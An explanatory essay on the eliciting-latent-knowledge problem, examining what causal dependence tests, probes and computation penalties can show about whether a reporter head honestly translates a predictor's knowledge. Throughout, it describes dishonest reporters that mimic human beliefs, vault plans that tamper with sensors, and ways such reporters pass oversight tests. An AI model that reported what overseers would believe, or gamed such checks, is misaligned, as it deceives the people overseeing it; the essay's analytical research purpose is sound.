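# What causal dependence tests can and cannot show about reporters in eliciting latent knowledge

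## Reporters, used representations and causal dependence tests

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. A model that predicts the world well may infer facts that observers never see. ELK is the problem of training such a model to report those facts truthfully, even when nobody can check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), introduced the name and the standard statement of the problem.

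One proposed safeguard is a causal test, which changes something inside the model that the model relies on and checks whether the reported answer changes too. If it does, the answer has at least some connection to what the model has worked out. It is harder than it looks to judge how much that connection matters, and ARC's own example is the easiest way to see why.

### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that guards a diamond. It has a camera and many actuators, which an AI system operates because no human knows how to work them all in combination. The system is built around a predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would record next. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then picks action sequences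 whose predicted footage this model scores highly.

Footage can look good when the diamond is gone. An action sequence might swap the diamond for a fake or put a screen in front of the lens. If the predictor gets the footage right in the second case, something in its computation has to reflect the screen, because the screen is why the footage looks as it does. Christiano and colleagues want to say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering in this sense. They propose adding a reporter, a second output head that shares the predictor's computation, reads its internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

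The obvious way to train a reporter is on easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, so any tampering is clumsy and people can label every scene with confidence. The hope is that the reporter will still answer truthfully when the scenes get harder. To show how this can fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and people both reason with Bayes nets, but different ones. A Bayes net is a graph of variables in which each variable's probability depends on its neighbours. Two reporters then fit the training data.

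The direct translator maps the predictor's variables onto the human's variables. For example, the predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" or "in a robber's pack". The translator finds the diamond among these points and sets the human's variable to its location.

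The human simulator takes only the footage and the action sequence from the predictor, runs human reasoning on them, and outputs what a human would believe. The direct translator instead outputs what the human should believe.

The honest translator and the human simulator give identical answers on the training set, because it consists of scenes that people understand. They therefore have the same loss, and gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss) doesn't favor the translator. If the labels contain human mistakes, the simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces the mistakes and the translator doesn't. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

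### Why one counterexample is enough

ARC's researchers treat the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a test case, made up of a hypothetical predictor and human, and then a bad reporter that the strategy could produce there. The builder can ask for details and try to show that the scenario contradicts itself. If the builder succeeds, the breaker has to find another scenario; otherwise, the builder has to find another strategy.

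One idea is to let a person operate the vault, plan some tampering and then label the scene. An operator who exploits software vulnerability number 9 knows about it, but an observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will notice nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates the observer now gets answers wrong in training. The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a better observer, one who checks every vulnerability a human could think of. This reporter does perfectly in training but fails later, when the vault's AI exploits some fact about transistors that no human understands.

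Or take a penalty on complicated reporters. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, and a translator only needs something like a dictionary, so the penalty ought to favour the translator. Here the breaker makes the predictor bigger. The simulator's cost stays where it was, the dictionary keeps growing, and beyond some size the simulator is the simpler of the two. (The report also considers a penalty on reading variables that come late in the predictor's computation, which bears directly on causal tests.)

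For a breaker's story to win, the model has to understand the question, its answer has to be unambiguously wrong, and it has to know that the answer is wrong. The clearest sign that it knows is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event took place. The scenario must also be consistent. Christiano's *My research methodology* gives an inconsistent example, in which an AI simulates physics at a very low level, including the computer it runs on. No computer can run a detailed simulation of itself, so the story didn't count against the training scheme. Christiano then found a consistent version that did, in which the AI's model is coarser but still alien to humans.

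One reason to hold a method to this standard is the fear that a strategy that works on systems of roughly human ability may fail soon after systems pass that level, leaving little time to find another. The other reason is convenience. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice, and a method that must work in every case must also work in toy cases simple enough to reason about on paper.

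Christiano and colleagues accept the objection that no real network does tidy inference in a Bayes net, but reply that it would be strange for an honest reporter to need a messy predictor in order to work. That seems right, but a counterexample shows only that a strategy could produce a dishonest reporter, not how often it would. One coherent reporter that passes a causal test and still gives a false answer is enough to show that passing does not certify honesty, though the test may still be useful evidence in ordinary cases.

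In 2021 the authors hoped for significant progress within a year towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since shifted its priorities. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an undated overview whose author speaks only for himself, describes ARC's main effort as estimating a model's behaviour from its weights without sampling outputs. It describes the item closest to ELK, a tool for telling whether an output looks good for the right reasons, as mostly on hold.

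### What it takes for a predictor to know something

All of this leans on the word "knows". Christiano and colleagues offer no formal definition. They give a list of features which, taken together, make it hard to deny that a model knew better. The model has answered a question with A, and the better answer was A′:

- The question is unambiguously about something in the real world; call it Z.
- A and A′ are very different answers.
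- Z has observable effects, and the human roughly understands them.
- The model understands how people talk about Z, and would answer correctly in cases where people could estimate Z for themselves.
- Z matters to the loss, in that the best output would be different if Z were different.
- Some feature of the model's computation correlates robustly with Z, and that correlation is causally responsible for the model's lower loss.
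- On the input in question, the same feature earns the model a lower loss than it would get in a counterfactual where A was the better answer.

These are not necessary conditions, and the authors admit that they don't know how to test for them in an arbitrary case. They bet that current proposals fail in cases so clear that the fuzziness doesn't matter.

The sixth item is the one that makes knowledge causal, and it requires more than it first seems to. Suppose the predictor has an internal variable that is high when there is a screen in front of the camera. On those inputs, the predicted footage shows an undisturbed diamond even though a robber is walking through the room. If we replace the variable with its value from an ordinary day, the prediction shows the robber. The real footage won't show him, so the loss goes up. The predictor therefore does better because the variable tracks tampering.

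Suppose a different variable tracks whether it is night. Robbers prefer the night, so this variable also correlates with tampering. It changes the predictor's output and lowers the loss because it gets the lighting right. Its correlation with tampering plays no part in either effect, and it would be odd to say that the predictor knows about the screen just because it knows the time. The night variable and the tampering variable are both used representations, meaning internal variables that change the predictor's output and help lower its loss. Only the tampering variable meets the sixth criterion for the fact that the question is about. Changing each variable and measuring the loss will show that both are used, but determining what each is used for takes further work.

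Christiano also puts the idea more briefly, saying that a model knows the value of X only when it behaves differently depending on that value, and does so to get a lower loss. By this standard, information the model doesn't use in this way doesn't count as knowledge, however easy it is to read from the network. The model also doesn't need to be aware that it relies on X. Christiano concedes that this notion of knowledge is not well defined, and regards this as the main way in which ELK is not well defined either. The vagueness matters most to anyone who wants to prove ELK impossible, since those arguments tend to depend on cases where it is unclear whether the model knows.

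### Use and dependence

If knowledge is a matter of what makes a difference to the predictor's behaviour, one might also require the reporter's answers to respond to the variables that the predictor uses. It is easy to confuse the two causal links involved, one from those variables to the predictor's behaviour and the other from the same variables to the reporter's answers.

Let z be the predictor's state on some input, that is, the values of all its internal variables. Let f(z) be the predictor's output, and let R(z, q) be the reporter's answer to a question q. An intervention on an internal variable v sets v to a chosen value a and recomputes everything downstream of it. We write z[v ← a] for the resulting state.

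- The predictor *uses* v if f(z[v ← a]) differs from f(z) for some inputs and values, and if its average loss is lower when v keeps its own value than when v takes substitute ones.
- The reporter *depends* on v, for the question q, if R(z[v ← a], q) differs from R(z, q) for some inputs and values.

Use is defined without R and dependence without f, so either can hold without the other. A causal dependence test needs evidence that the predictor uses v, followed by an intervention on v to see whether the reporter's answer changes. The intervention also changes whatever the predictor computes from v, so the answer may change because R reads v itself or because R reads something computed from v.

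It is simple to construct a case in which a reporter depends on a representation that the network does not use. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe a network whose internal layer has two parts. One part contains a readable model of the world, but the rest of the network takes input only from the other. A probe (a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations) trained on the readable part will give excellent answers, even though they depend on variables the network does not use. Li and colleagues point out that this can easily happen by accident, because in a large enough layer some linear map will probably pick out some simple fact about the world, whether or not the network uses it.

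*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on vision models that count objects in images. Probes recover the count very well from the final-layer positions that correspond to the objects, yet replacing the activations at those positions has no effect on the model's prediction. In the middle layers, replacing the activations flips the prediction, although probes find hardly any count information there. A reporter that learned to read the final-layer positions would score well without depending on anything the model still uses.

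Research on networks has mostly tested whether they use their representations. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses a network that predicts legal moves in a board game. Researchers train a probe to read the state of the board from the frozen network, then alter the network's internal representation of the board and check whether the predicted moves change as the rules require. The moves do change this way, which is good evidence that the network uses the representation to predict them. The probe plays no part in producing the moves, so the result is evidence about the representation. It does not show whether a richer reporter reads that same representation, or what the reporter does with it.

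Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate represented from used information as a principle, and also distinguish causal relevance from causal role. If changing a component changes behaviour, the component is causally relevant, but the same effect can fit several accounts of what the component does. The paper is about the internals of a single network, but the point applies to reporters with little change. A test can show that an answer depends on v without showing how the reporter gets from v to the answer.

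### Deleting, patching and steering

Researchers have three common ways of changing v.

Deletion removes one piece of information from a model's activations and leaves the rest as intact as possible. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) trains a linear classifier to predict a property from the activations, projects the activations onto the directions the classifier does not use, and repeats until no linear classifier can find the property. It then measures how well the model performs its main task. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) applies this method to subject–verb agreement, because a model that uses an encoding of singular and plural should get worse at agreement without it. As *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes, the original amnesic probing experiments found that how well a probe reads a property does not necessarily correspond to how much the task relies on it.

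It is hard to remove only the target property. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, show that these two newer methods remove a property in a more targeted way than the original projection, which also makes random changes to the representation. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers disable certain components of a language model, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input. A small effect from removing information is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use it.

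Patching, or interchange intervention, replaces v with the value it takes on another input. For example, an experimenter can run the predictor on a scene with a screen in front of the camera, save the value of v, and insert it into a run on an ordinary scene. If v carries what the experimenter thinks it does, the output should now suit a screened camera. This prediction is more specific than the one deletion tests, because the output has to change in a particular direction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) include such a swap in their protocol for causal claims in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research. They also recommend a necessity score, which is one minus the ratio of the model's performance with a component replaced to its normal performance. If accuracy fell from 90% to 30%, the score would be about 0.67. They advise comparing this with the result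 of replacing random components of the same size.

Steering adds a vector αd to the activations h at some layer, where d is a direction and α sets the strength. A common choice for d is the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as those a model refuses and those it answers. A related method fixes a single variable at a chosen value. Li and colleagues describe a network, trained to predict the next character of product reviews, in which one neuron tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative text when researchers held the neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. Steering may push a network into states that no input would produce. Barez and colleagues accept steering as evidence of causal influence but warn that it does not, by itself, explain the mechanism.

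All three are usually aimed at the predictor's output. Point them at R(z, q) instead and they test dependence.

### Which reporters a passed test excludes

A causal dependence test checks what R takes as input. The question is which functions R it thereby excludes.

A causal dependence test can rule out some bad reporters immediately. If R(z[v ← a], q) differs from R(z, q), then R does not always answer yes. R also does not rely only on the original footage and action sequence, which the intervention leaves unchanged, or only on a part of the state that v does not affect. These are real failures worth ruling out.

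Many possible reporters remain after causal dependence tests, as a toy example shows. Suppose the predictor's state consists of ten on-or-off variables, giving 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible states, and there is a single yes-or-no question. A reporter assigns an answer to every state, so there are 2<sup>1024</sup> possible reporters. A test compares the answers on two states. Requiring only that the answers differ eliminates half of the reporters, and requiring that both also be correct eliminates three quarters. After a hundred of the stricter tests on separate pairs of states, 200 answers are fixed and 824 are free, so 2<sup>824</sup> reporters remain.

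The count treats all functions as equally likely, although training favours some over others. A simple function that gives the right answer on 200 states may well give it on the rest. But that reassurance depends on an assumption about what training favours, and the human simulator was a problem in the first place because nobody could be sure that assumption held.

The important cases are reporters that respond to v but aren't honest translations. Such a reporter may treat the predictor's variables as clues and infer conclusions that the predictor never reached. It may also simulate a human, and respond to v because the footage it shows the simulated human depends on v. The problem may also be in the predictor, if training or a person has arranged its internals so that the variable under test responds as the experimenter expects while the computation that matters runs elsewhere.

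## A reporter that draws its own conclusions from what it reads

Suppose the SmartVault's predictor computes two bits while predicting the footage. E is 1 when someone has entered the vault, and L is 1 when the diamond's case is unlocked. E determines whether a figure appears in the footage, and L determines the colour of a lamp on the case. From E and L the predictor computes a third bit, T, which stands for theft and determines whether the case looks empty. In this example, anyone who finds the case unlocked takes the diamond, so T is 1 exactly when E and L are both 1.

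Two reporters answer the question "Has someone stolen the diamond?" The reading reporter looks up T and answers yes if it is 1. The inferring reporter reads E and L instead of T and answers yes if both are 1, repeating a step the predictor has already done.

A causal dependence test on E and L gives these results:

| E set to | L set to | T, recomputed | Reading reporter | Inferring reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
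| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

The two reporters give the same answer in every row, so an intervention on E or L changes both answers or neither. Running the test on more inputs won't distinguish the reporters, and neither will requiring correct answers, because both reporters are right every time.

Other reporters fit the table too. Three bits have eight combinations, but only four occur because the predictor always sets T from E and L. The table doesn't constrain a reporter's answers on the other four, so 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 functions of E, L and T fit it, and no intervention on E and L can tell them apart. One of these functions ignores T, one depends only on T, and the other fourteen are mixtures.

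### Setting the theft bit directly

A sharper test holds E and L fixed and sets T by hand. If E and L are both 1, the reading reporter and the inferring reporter both initially answer yes. Setting T to 0 changes the reading reporter's answer to no but not the inferring reporter's. Likewise, if E and L are both 0, setting T to 1 changes the reading reporter's answer to yes, while the inferring reporter's answer stays no.

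One trial may not be enough for the mixtures. For example, a reporter that answers yes when at least two of the three bits are 1 also fits the table. Changing T changes this reporter's answer only when E and L differ, because two equal bits already form a majority. An experimenter who only tried the case where E and L are both 1 would wrongly conclude that the reporter ignores T.

The sharper test needs a T that exists separately from E and L and that the experimenter has found. The usual approach is to train a probe to detect theft, but a probe can succeed even when there is no T, because a linear probe only has to add E and L and output "theft" when the sum is above 1.5. An experimenter who mistakes the probe's direction for a theft variable and pushes the activations along it is changing E and L. The inferring reporter will then change its answer as if it had been reading T.

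Checking the predictor's own output gives some protection against this mistake. Setting a real T to 1 should make the case look empty and leave the figure and the lamp as they were. If either of them changes too, the intervention has altered something besides T. The opposite error is also possible. If the network keeps a second copy of T and the reporter reads that copy, changing the original doesn't affect the reporter's answer, so an honest reader looks like a reporter that reasons for itself. No ordinary input produces an unlocked case, an intruder and no theft, so training never settled what any reporter should say in that situation.

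Now suppose the predictor never computes T. The camera might show only the corridor and the lamp, so that the footage never depends on theft and the predictor gains nothing by working out whether one occurred. The sharper test then has nothing to act on, and an experimenter who fails to find T cannot easily tell whether it is missing or well hidden. Any reporter that answers the question has to infer for itself whether there was a theft. This isn't necessarily a defect, because in this world the inferring reporter's answer is true and more useful than no answer. But the answer is only as reliable as the reporter's rule for inferring it, and nothing in the predictor checks that rule.

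### A guard opens the case

Adding one more bit, G, which is 1 when the entrant is a guard, is enough to break the rule. The predictor uses G because guards' uniforms show up in the footage. Guards sometimes unlock the case to clean it, and they don't steal, so a theft now happens only when E and L are 1 and G is 0. The inferring reporter still answers from E and L alone, perhaps because no guard opened the case in any of its training scenes.

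When a guard enters and unlocks the case, this reporter answers that someone has stolen the diamond. If the experimenter sets either E or L to 0, the answer changes to no. The reporter's answer depends, in the expected direction, on two variables that the predictor uses, so it passes the test even though its original answer is false. If the experimenter runs the stricter version on scenes without guards, the reporter answers correctly for all four combinations.

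Intervening on G would expose the problem, because changing G from 1 to 0 turns a cleaning into a theft while the reporter's answer stays yes. But the experimenter has to think of testing G. A large predictor uses a huge number of variables, and identifying the ones that bear on theft requires much of the knowledge needed to answer the question.

This mistake is a false alarm. With a different variable, the reporter would give false reassurance, which is worse. Suppose a thief can cut through the floor beneath the case and take the diamond without entering the vault or touching the lock. The predictor has a bit for the hole, but the reporter ignores it and says the diamond is safe. Its answer still depends on E and L as much as before.

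### Self-reasoning reporters

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a forum post for readers new to the problem, groups reporters like this with others that work out answers themselves when they should be looking them up in the predictor. The post argues that the human simulator is one of these, reasoning roughly as a human would, and that people misread it as an AI that wants to look good to humans. A reporter could also reason with concepts no human uses and still get every training question right.

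First suppose there is no predictor, and we train an AI directly on questions that humans can work out, paired with correct answers. The AI is more likely to learn to work out the answers than to predict what humans think, because predicting humans adds a step and saves none of the reasoning. Whichever it learns, it will fail on questions much harder than any human can answer, because nothing in its training gave it the ability to answer them.

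This is why ELK has a predictor. Sensor data contain much more than people can label, so a model trained to predict them can learn things that nobody could have taught it. A reporter that looks things up in such a model might answer hard questions as easily as simple ones. But if the predictor is large and its concepts are strange, looking things up may be more complicated than reasoning from the predictor's inputs, and training may then produce a reporter that reasons this way instead. According to the post, such a reporter's abilities would probably extend only slightly into some new areas, because learning to answer fewer questions is easier than learning to answer more.

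That seems right for a reporter that reads only the predictor's inputs. A causal dependence test would also catch that reporter, because intervening on later variables would not change its answers. The inferring reporter, however, gets E and L from the predictor. If the predictor detects an entry that no human could, this reporter will correctly report a theft that every human observer missed. It makes only the last inference itself, and its answer is wrong when that inference is wrong, as with the guard. The post's conclusion about harder questions therefore applies to it in part, depending on how much it takes from the predictor and how much it infers itself.

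Relying on the predictor for most of its work also makes this reporter hard to detect by checking its past answers, because it could be right about hard scenes for a long time. A reporter that reasoned from the footage alone would start making mistakes as soon as the scenes became too hard for people.

### When computing is part of translating

Banning reporters from computing anything would not fix this, because honest translators compute too. Even the direct translator has to search the predictor's points in space to find the diamond. Christiano and colleagues also mention a translator that checks whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal. Or the predictor might model the world in terms of low-level physics, and the translator might have to work through fields, atoms, molecules and solid bodies to count the people in a room, which takes far more computation than combining two bits.

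Since the amount of computation doesn't separate translation from inference, it is better to look at what the computation relies on. Going from "the diamond is at this point" and "the walls are here" to "the diamond is in the vault" relies only on what "in the vault" means. But concluding that "someone stole the diamond" from "someone entered" and "the case is unlocked" relies on an assumption about the world, namely how people behave around unlocked cases, and that assumption is sometimes false.

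Whether "E and L" is a translation or a guess depends on the question. It is a perfect translation for "Was someone in the vault while the case was unlocked?", whether or not there is a guard, but a guess for "Has someone stolen the diamond?" A causal test depends only on the function and the answers it gives, not on what the question means, so it treats the two cases alike.

The distinction isn't sharp. Someone who counts people by counting human-shaped arrangements of atoms relies partly on the meaning of "person" and partly on the assumption that nobody has put mannequins in the room. Most translations of everyday concepts probably rely on similar assumptions. Such an assumption matters when the predictor contains information that would show it to be false, as it does when G is 1.

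### What a predictor knows but has not worked out

If the predictor has E and L but never combines them, does it know about the theft? Philosophers and logicians face a version of this problem. Standard formal models of belief, which go back to the logician Jaakko Hintikka, assume that an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. Nobody has this property, called logical omniscience. To avoid assuming it, Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, proposed a logic that separates the beliefs an agent explicitly holds from the implicit ones that follow from them. In these terms, E and L are explicit beliefs of the predictor, and T is an implicit one only if the predictor also holds the rule for inferring T from E and L. If the reporter supplies that rule, T is the reporter's belief and not even an implicit belief of the predictor.

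The philosopher Robert Stalnaker treats knowing whether something is so as the ability to make one's actions depend on whether it is so. On this view, an agent already knows a conclusion that is one trivial step away, because it could act on that conclusion whenever it mattered. This suits people better than it suits a trained network with fixed weights. If no part of the network combines E and L, no input will make it act on the theft, however short the missing step is. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that standard Bayesian models assume an agent can access everything instantly, and he doubts that a more realistic model can leave out the details of how a particular mind works.

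Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, has tried to sort these cases by how much they would demand of a reporter. At the most demanding level, level 3, the predictor counts as knowing anything that can be inferred from its activity. If the predictor knows how someone has set up a row of dominoes, the reporter has to know how they fall. Demski accepts that such a reporter would know far more than the predictor can realistically be said to know. The extra knowledge is harmless for safety but probably impossible to compute.

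Level 2 counts only what is cheap to work out. Demski's illustration is a book that explains a very fast sorting algorithm. Someone who owns the book knows how to write the algorithm in a practical sense, and someone who owns an encrypted copy doesn't. The provisional definition asks for a program that reads a record of the predictor's computation and outputs two bits, one for whether it can decide the question in this case and one for the answer. If the program has length k and takes time t, the predictor knows the answer at bound b when

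k + log t < b

and the program says that it can decide. A program of length 6 that runs for 8 steps scores 6 + log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 9, so the answer counts as known for any bound above 9. The program has to be right whenever it claims to be able to decide, which stops a program that always says yes from counting as knowledge. Demski admits a loophole, because the program could claim to decide only one particular situation and memorise the answer to it.

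Level 1 requires the predictor to know that it knows. Someone might insist that water is made of tiny demons and still make every prediction that ordinary chemistry makes. A slightly different version of this person could report the chemistry, but the person doesn't know that, so they fail level 1. Deceiving someone seems to require awareness that one could have told the truth, so level 1 might be enough to rule out deception. Demski had no formal definition of it.

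In the vault example, whether the theft counts as known depends on the level. When the predictor has E, L and G but no T, the theft counts as known at level 2, because the program that checks all three bits is tiny. The program that checks only E and L doesn't qualify, because it also gives an answer in the guard's case, and that answer is wrong. By this standard the predictor knew better than the inferring reporter. At level 1 the theft would count as known only if the predictor also had some grasp of its own ability to report it.

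Demski also separates two ways the vault's AI could cause harm. It may use what it knows against people, for example by launching itself into space with the diamond while every sensor looks normal. Or it may understand that a burglar is fooling the sensors and do nothing, because its reward is unaffected. A T that the predictor could compute but never does belongs with the second danger, and Demski thinks level 2 is a reasonable way to describe what the AI could have taken into account. For the first danger, Demski conjectures that an AI that can make plans relying on a fact must also know that fact at a fairly low bound.

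### Christiano's hope for a bound

Demski's worry was that if the right translation can be arbitrarily complex, no training procedure will find it. Christiano agreed that the translator has no fixed limit, but thought it might have a limit relative to the predictor. Its complexity could be, say, a thousandth of the predictor's, growing as the predictor grows. Learning the two together would then be not much harder than learning the predictor alone. The hope comes from Christiano's narrower notion of knowledge, on which a model knows only what it uses to lower its loss. Roughly,

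complexity of the reporter ≤ complexity of the part of the predictor in use + complexity of the human's model.

Christiano hopes that the predictor already uses everything the reporter has to report, so describing it should take no more resources than the predictor used on it, plus some for expressing it in human terms. He does not claim to have proved this.

The bound depends on the narrow notion of knowledge, which excludes some facts people would want to know. Once a screen covers the camera, what happens behind it no longer affects the footage. If the predictor has worked out that the screen is there, knowing about a theft behind it wouldn't lower the predictor's loss. On Christiano's definition, the predictor therefore doesn't know about the theft, and the bound doesn't cover a reporter that does. There are two partial replies. First, the footage may still depend on the theft, as in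 a story Christiano and colleagues tell about a fake screen that later rips and reveals it. Second, people may not need to ask about the theft. They can ask whether the camera shows what is really in the room, and the predictor does use the answer to that. Christiano and colleagues think that question would be enough to reject plans that involve tampering.

So a reporter could stay within the bound and be honest about everything the predictor uses, but it would have to decline some questions or mark its answers to them as its own guesses. A causal dependence test doesn't check whether it does this. In the guard's case, the test gives the same result whether the reporter presents the theft as the predictor's finding or as its own guess.

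### Limits on what the reporter can do

Another approach is to make the reporter too weak to reason. If it can read only a single bit, it can't combine E and L, so correct answers on all four combinations would show that the predictor has a T. This idea is older in research on probes, where a powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself and researchers may wrongly credit the representation.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the problem. Their main task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have no grammatical pattern, so a probe can do well only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity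 as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network was only 0.1 points better on the real task but far better at memorising the control task's arbitrary labels. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy on the real task and raised selectivity to 16.6. The most popular way to constrain probes was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but it didn't reliably help.

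Hewitt and Liang's error analysis contains something close to the inferring reporter. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the neural probe often labelled "Systems" a plural proper noun when the correct label was singular. They suspect that the probe read "looks plural" and "is a proper noun" separately and combined them itself, which the linear probe was less able to do. If they are right, changing either feature would change the probe's answer, so the probe would pass a dependence test on both while still giving the wrong label.

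Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the answer to the worry that high accuracy only reflects a strong probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses control tasks to test probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching works more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

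A causal test shows that the answer depends on v, and a control task gives some idea of how much the reporter could be doing with v. But control tasks can misjudge a probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, less than 20 points below its score on the real task. That gap, called selectivity, would have ranked it as the worst probe in the comparison, while the paper's other evidence pointed the other way. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that the representation can't help with random labels. A representation that makes words easy to identify helps the probe memorise their labels, so the control score no longer measures the probe alone.

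A more basic problem for ELK is that control tasks detect memorising, and the inferring reporter has almost nothing to memorise. The linear probe that adds E and L and compares the sum with 1.5 belongs to the most selective family that Hewitt and Liang tested. It would do badly on random labels but would still infer the theft from E and L.

A tighter limit would stop it, but would also stop honest reporters that need to compute. Hewitt and Liang found a mild form of this problem on a harder task, identifying the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. Even after they tuned every probe for selectivity, the most accurate was a neural network with two hidden layers, at 92.8% against 91.0% for the simplest probe. They concluded that the simpler probe could not extract some information about sentence structure. With ELK the gap could be much larger, because the counterexample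 to penalising complicated reporters applies here too. If the predictor is big enough, any limit loose enough to allow the translator also allows a human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues consider limiting a reporter's computation time more promising than limiting its size. A translator can reuse the inference the predictor has already done, whereas a reporter that reasons for itself has to start again. The translator's advantage might grow as the predictor does, but it disappears if the training questions are easy, because reasoning from scratch then takes little computation too. The approach would therefore need a training set of questions that are hard to reason through, easy to look up in the predictor's results, and still possible for people to answer correctly. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that someone will build such a training set, and left this as an open direction.

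## A human simulator that depends on the predictor's state

A human simulator depends on the predictor's state, so a causal dependence test may not catch it. It uses far less information from the predictor than the inferring reporter does, because it needs only what a person watching the vault would see. But that includes the footage the camera will record next, which the predictor computes.

The predicted footage is a used representation, because getting it wrong raises the loss. The simulator's answer also responds to earlier variables that affect the footage. Suppose a robber takes the diamond behind a screen that shows the undisturbed room. The predicted footage looks normal, so the simulator answers that the diamond is safe. If an experimenter sets the predictor's screen variable to "no screen", the predicted footage shows the robber leaving with the diamond, and the simulator's answer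 changes to "stolen".

The simulator passes a test on the variable that records the tampering, even though its original answer was false. The direct translator does worse on this test. It answers "stolen" both times, because removing the screen doesn't bring the diamond back.

The result reverses if the experimenter asks whether the camera shows what is really in the room. The translator's answer then changes but the simulator's doesn't, because a person would trust the footage both times. The simulator's answer still depends on the variable for some values. If the experimenter sets the variable to a badly hung screen with a visible edge, the simulator answers that the camera is not showing the room.

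### Charging for late variables

Christiano and colleagues consider a repair based on the order in which the predictor computes things. The predictor computes the predicted footage last, because after that it has nothing left to compute. A direct translator should be able to answer from variables computed earlier, such as those for the diamond, so a reporter that needs the footage is suspicious.

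They therefore let the reporter choose which of the predictor's activations to read, and charge it for all the computation needed to produce them. On its own, this charge would push the reporter to read the raw inputs and redo the predictor's work, so they add a second charge for the reporter's own computation. Training then minimises

error on the labelled questions + λ × (computation behind the activations read + the reporter's own computation),

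where λ sets how much computation matters relative to accuracy. Their pseudocode uses a simpler version with the same effect. The reporter gets the initial footage, the actions and the random noise from which the predictor generates its state, and pays for its running time. Anything it wants from further along it has to recompute.

To see why this might work, suppose the predictor works through events in order, using one unit of computation per step. At step 10, a robber puts up a fake screen and takes the diamond. At step 50, the screen rips and the camera shows an empty pedestal. The translator can answer "stolen" after 10 steps. The simulator's answer depends on whether a person will ever see evidence of the theft, so it needs all 50.

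### The competent robber

The counterexample starts from a very large predictor, in which using each further variable takes a lot of computation. A reporter can therefore save computation by looking for an argument that settles the question early. An honest reporter would stop as soon as it found an argument that the diamond is safe, or that it isn't. A dishonest one can answer "safe" as soon as it finds an argument that *either* the diamond will be safe *or* people will believe it is. This gives it an extra way to stop early without making it less accurate in training, because people judge the training scenes correctly.

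Suppose a robber first hacks the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place. The robber is skilled enough to leave no clue, and will go ahead with the theft only if nobody can detect it. At the moment of the hack, the predictor hasn't yet computed whether the robber will get the diamond, but it has already determined what people will believe. The dishonest reporter stops at that point and answers "safe". If the hack comes at step 5 and the theft at step 20, this reporter is penalised for 5 steps and the translator for 20, so the penalty favours the dishonest reporter.

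This reporter never reads the predicted footage and instead answers from an early variable that records the hack. If an experimenter sets that variable to "no hack", a competent robber gives up, the diamond is safe, and the reporter's answer stays the same. But a reckless robber would take the diamond anyway, in full view of the camera, so the same intervention makes the reporter read further, find the theft and change its answer from "safe" to "stolen". The reporter therefore passes a causal dependence test on an upstream variable, which one would hope only honest reporters could pass.

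The story depends on the shortcut sometimes saving computation during training. For that to happen, people's belief must be settled before the fact is in some of the easy scenes. This assumption seems modest, and in the worst-case setting it only has to be possible. Christiano and colleagues add that the tampering may come from the vault's own action sequences rather than from a robber. That is worse, because if this is the only kind of tampering that gets the answer "safe", a search for plans with good answers will tend to find it.

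The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reviews a contest that drew 197 proposals. Some of them penalized the reporter for the number of variables it read instead of for reading late ones. This fails for a similar reason, since predicting what people will believe can require fewer variables than determining what is true.

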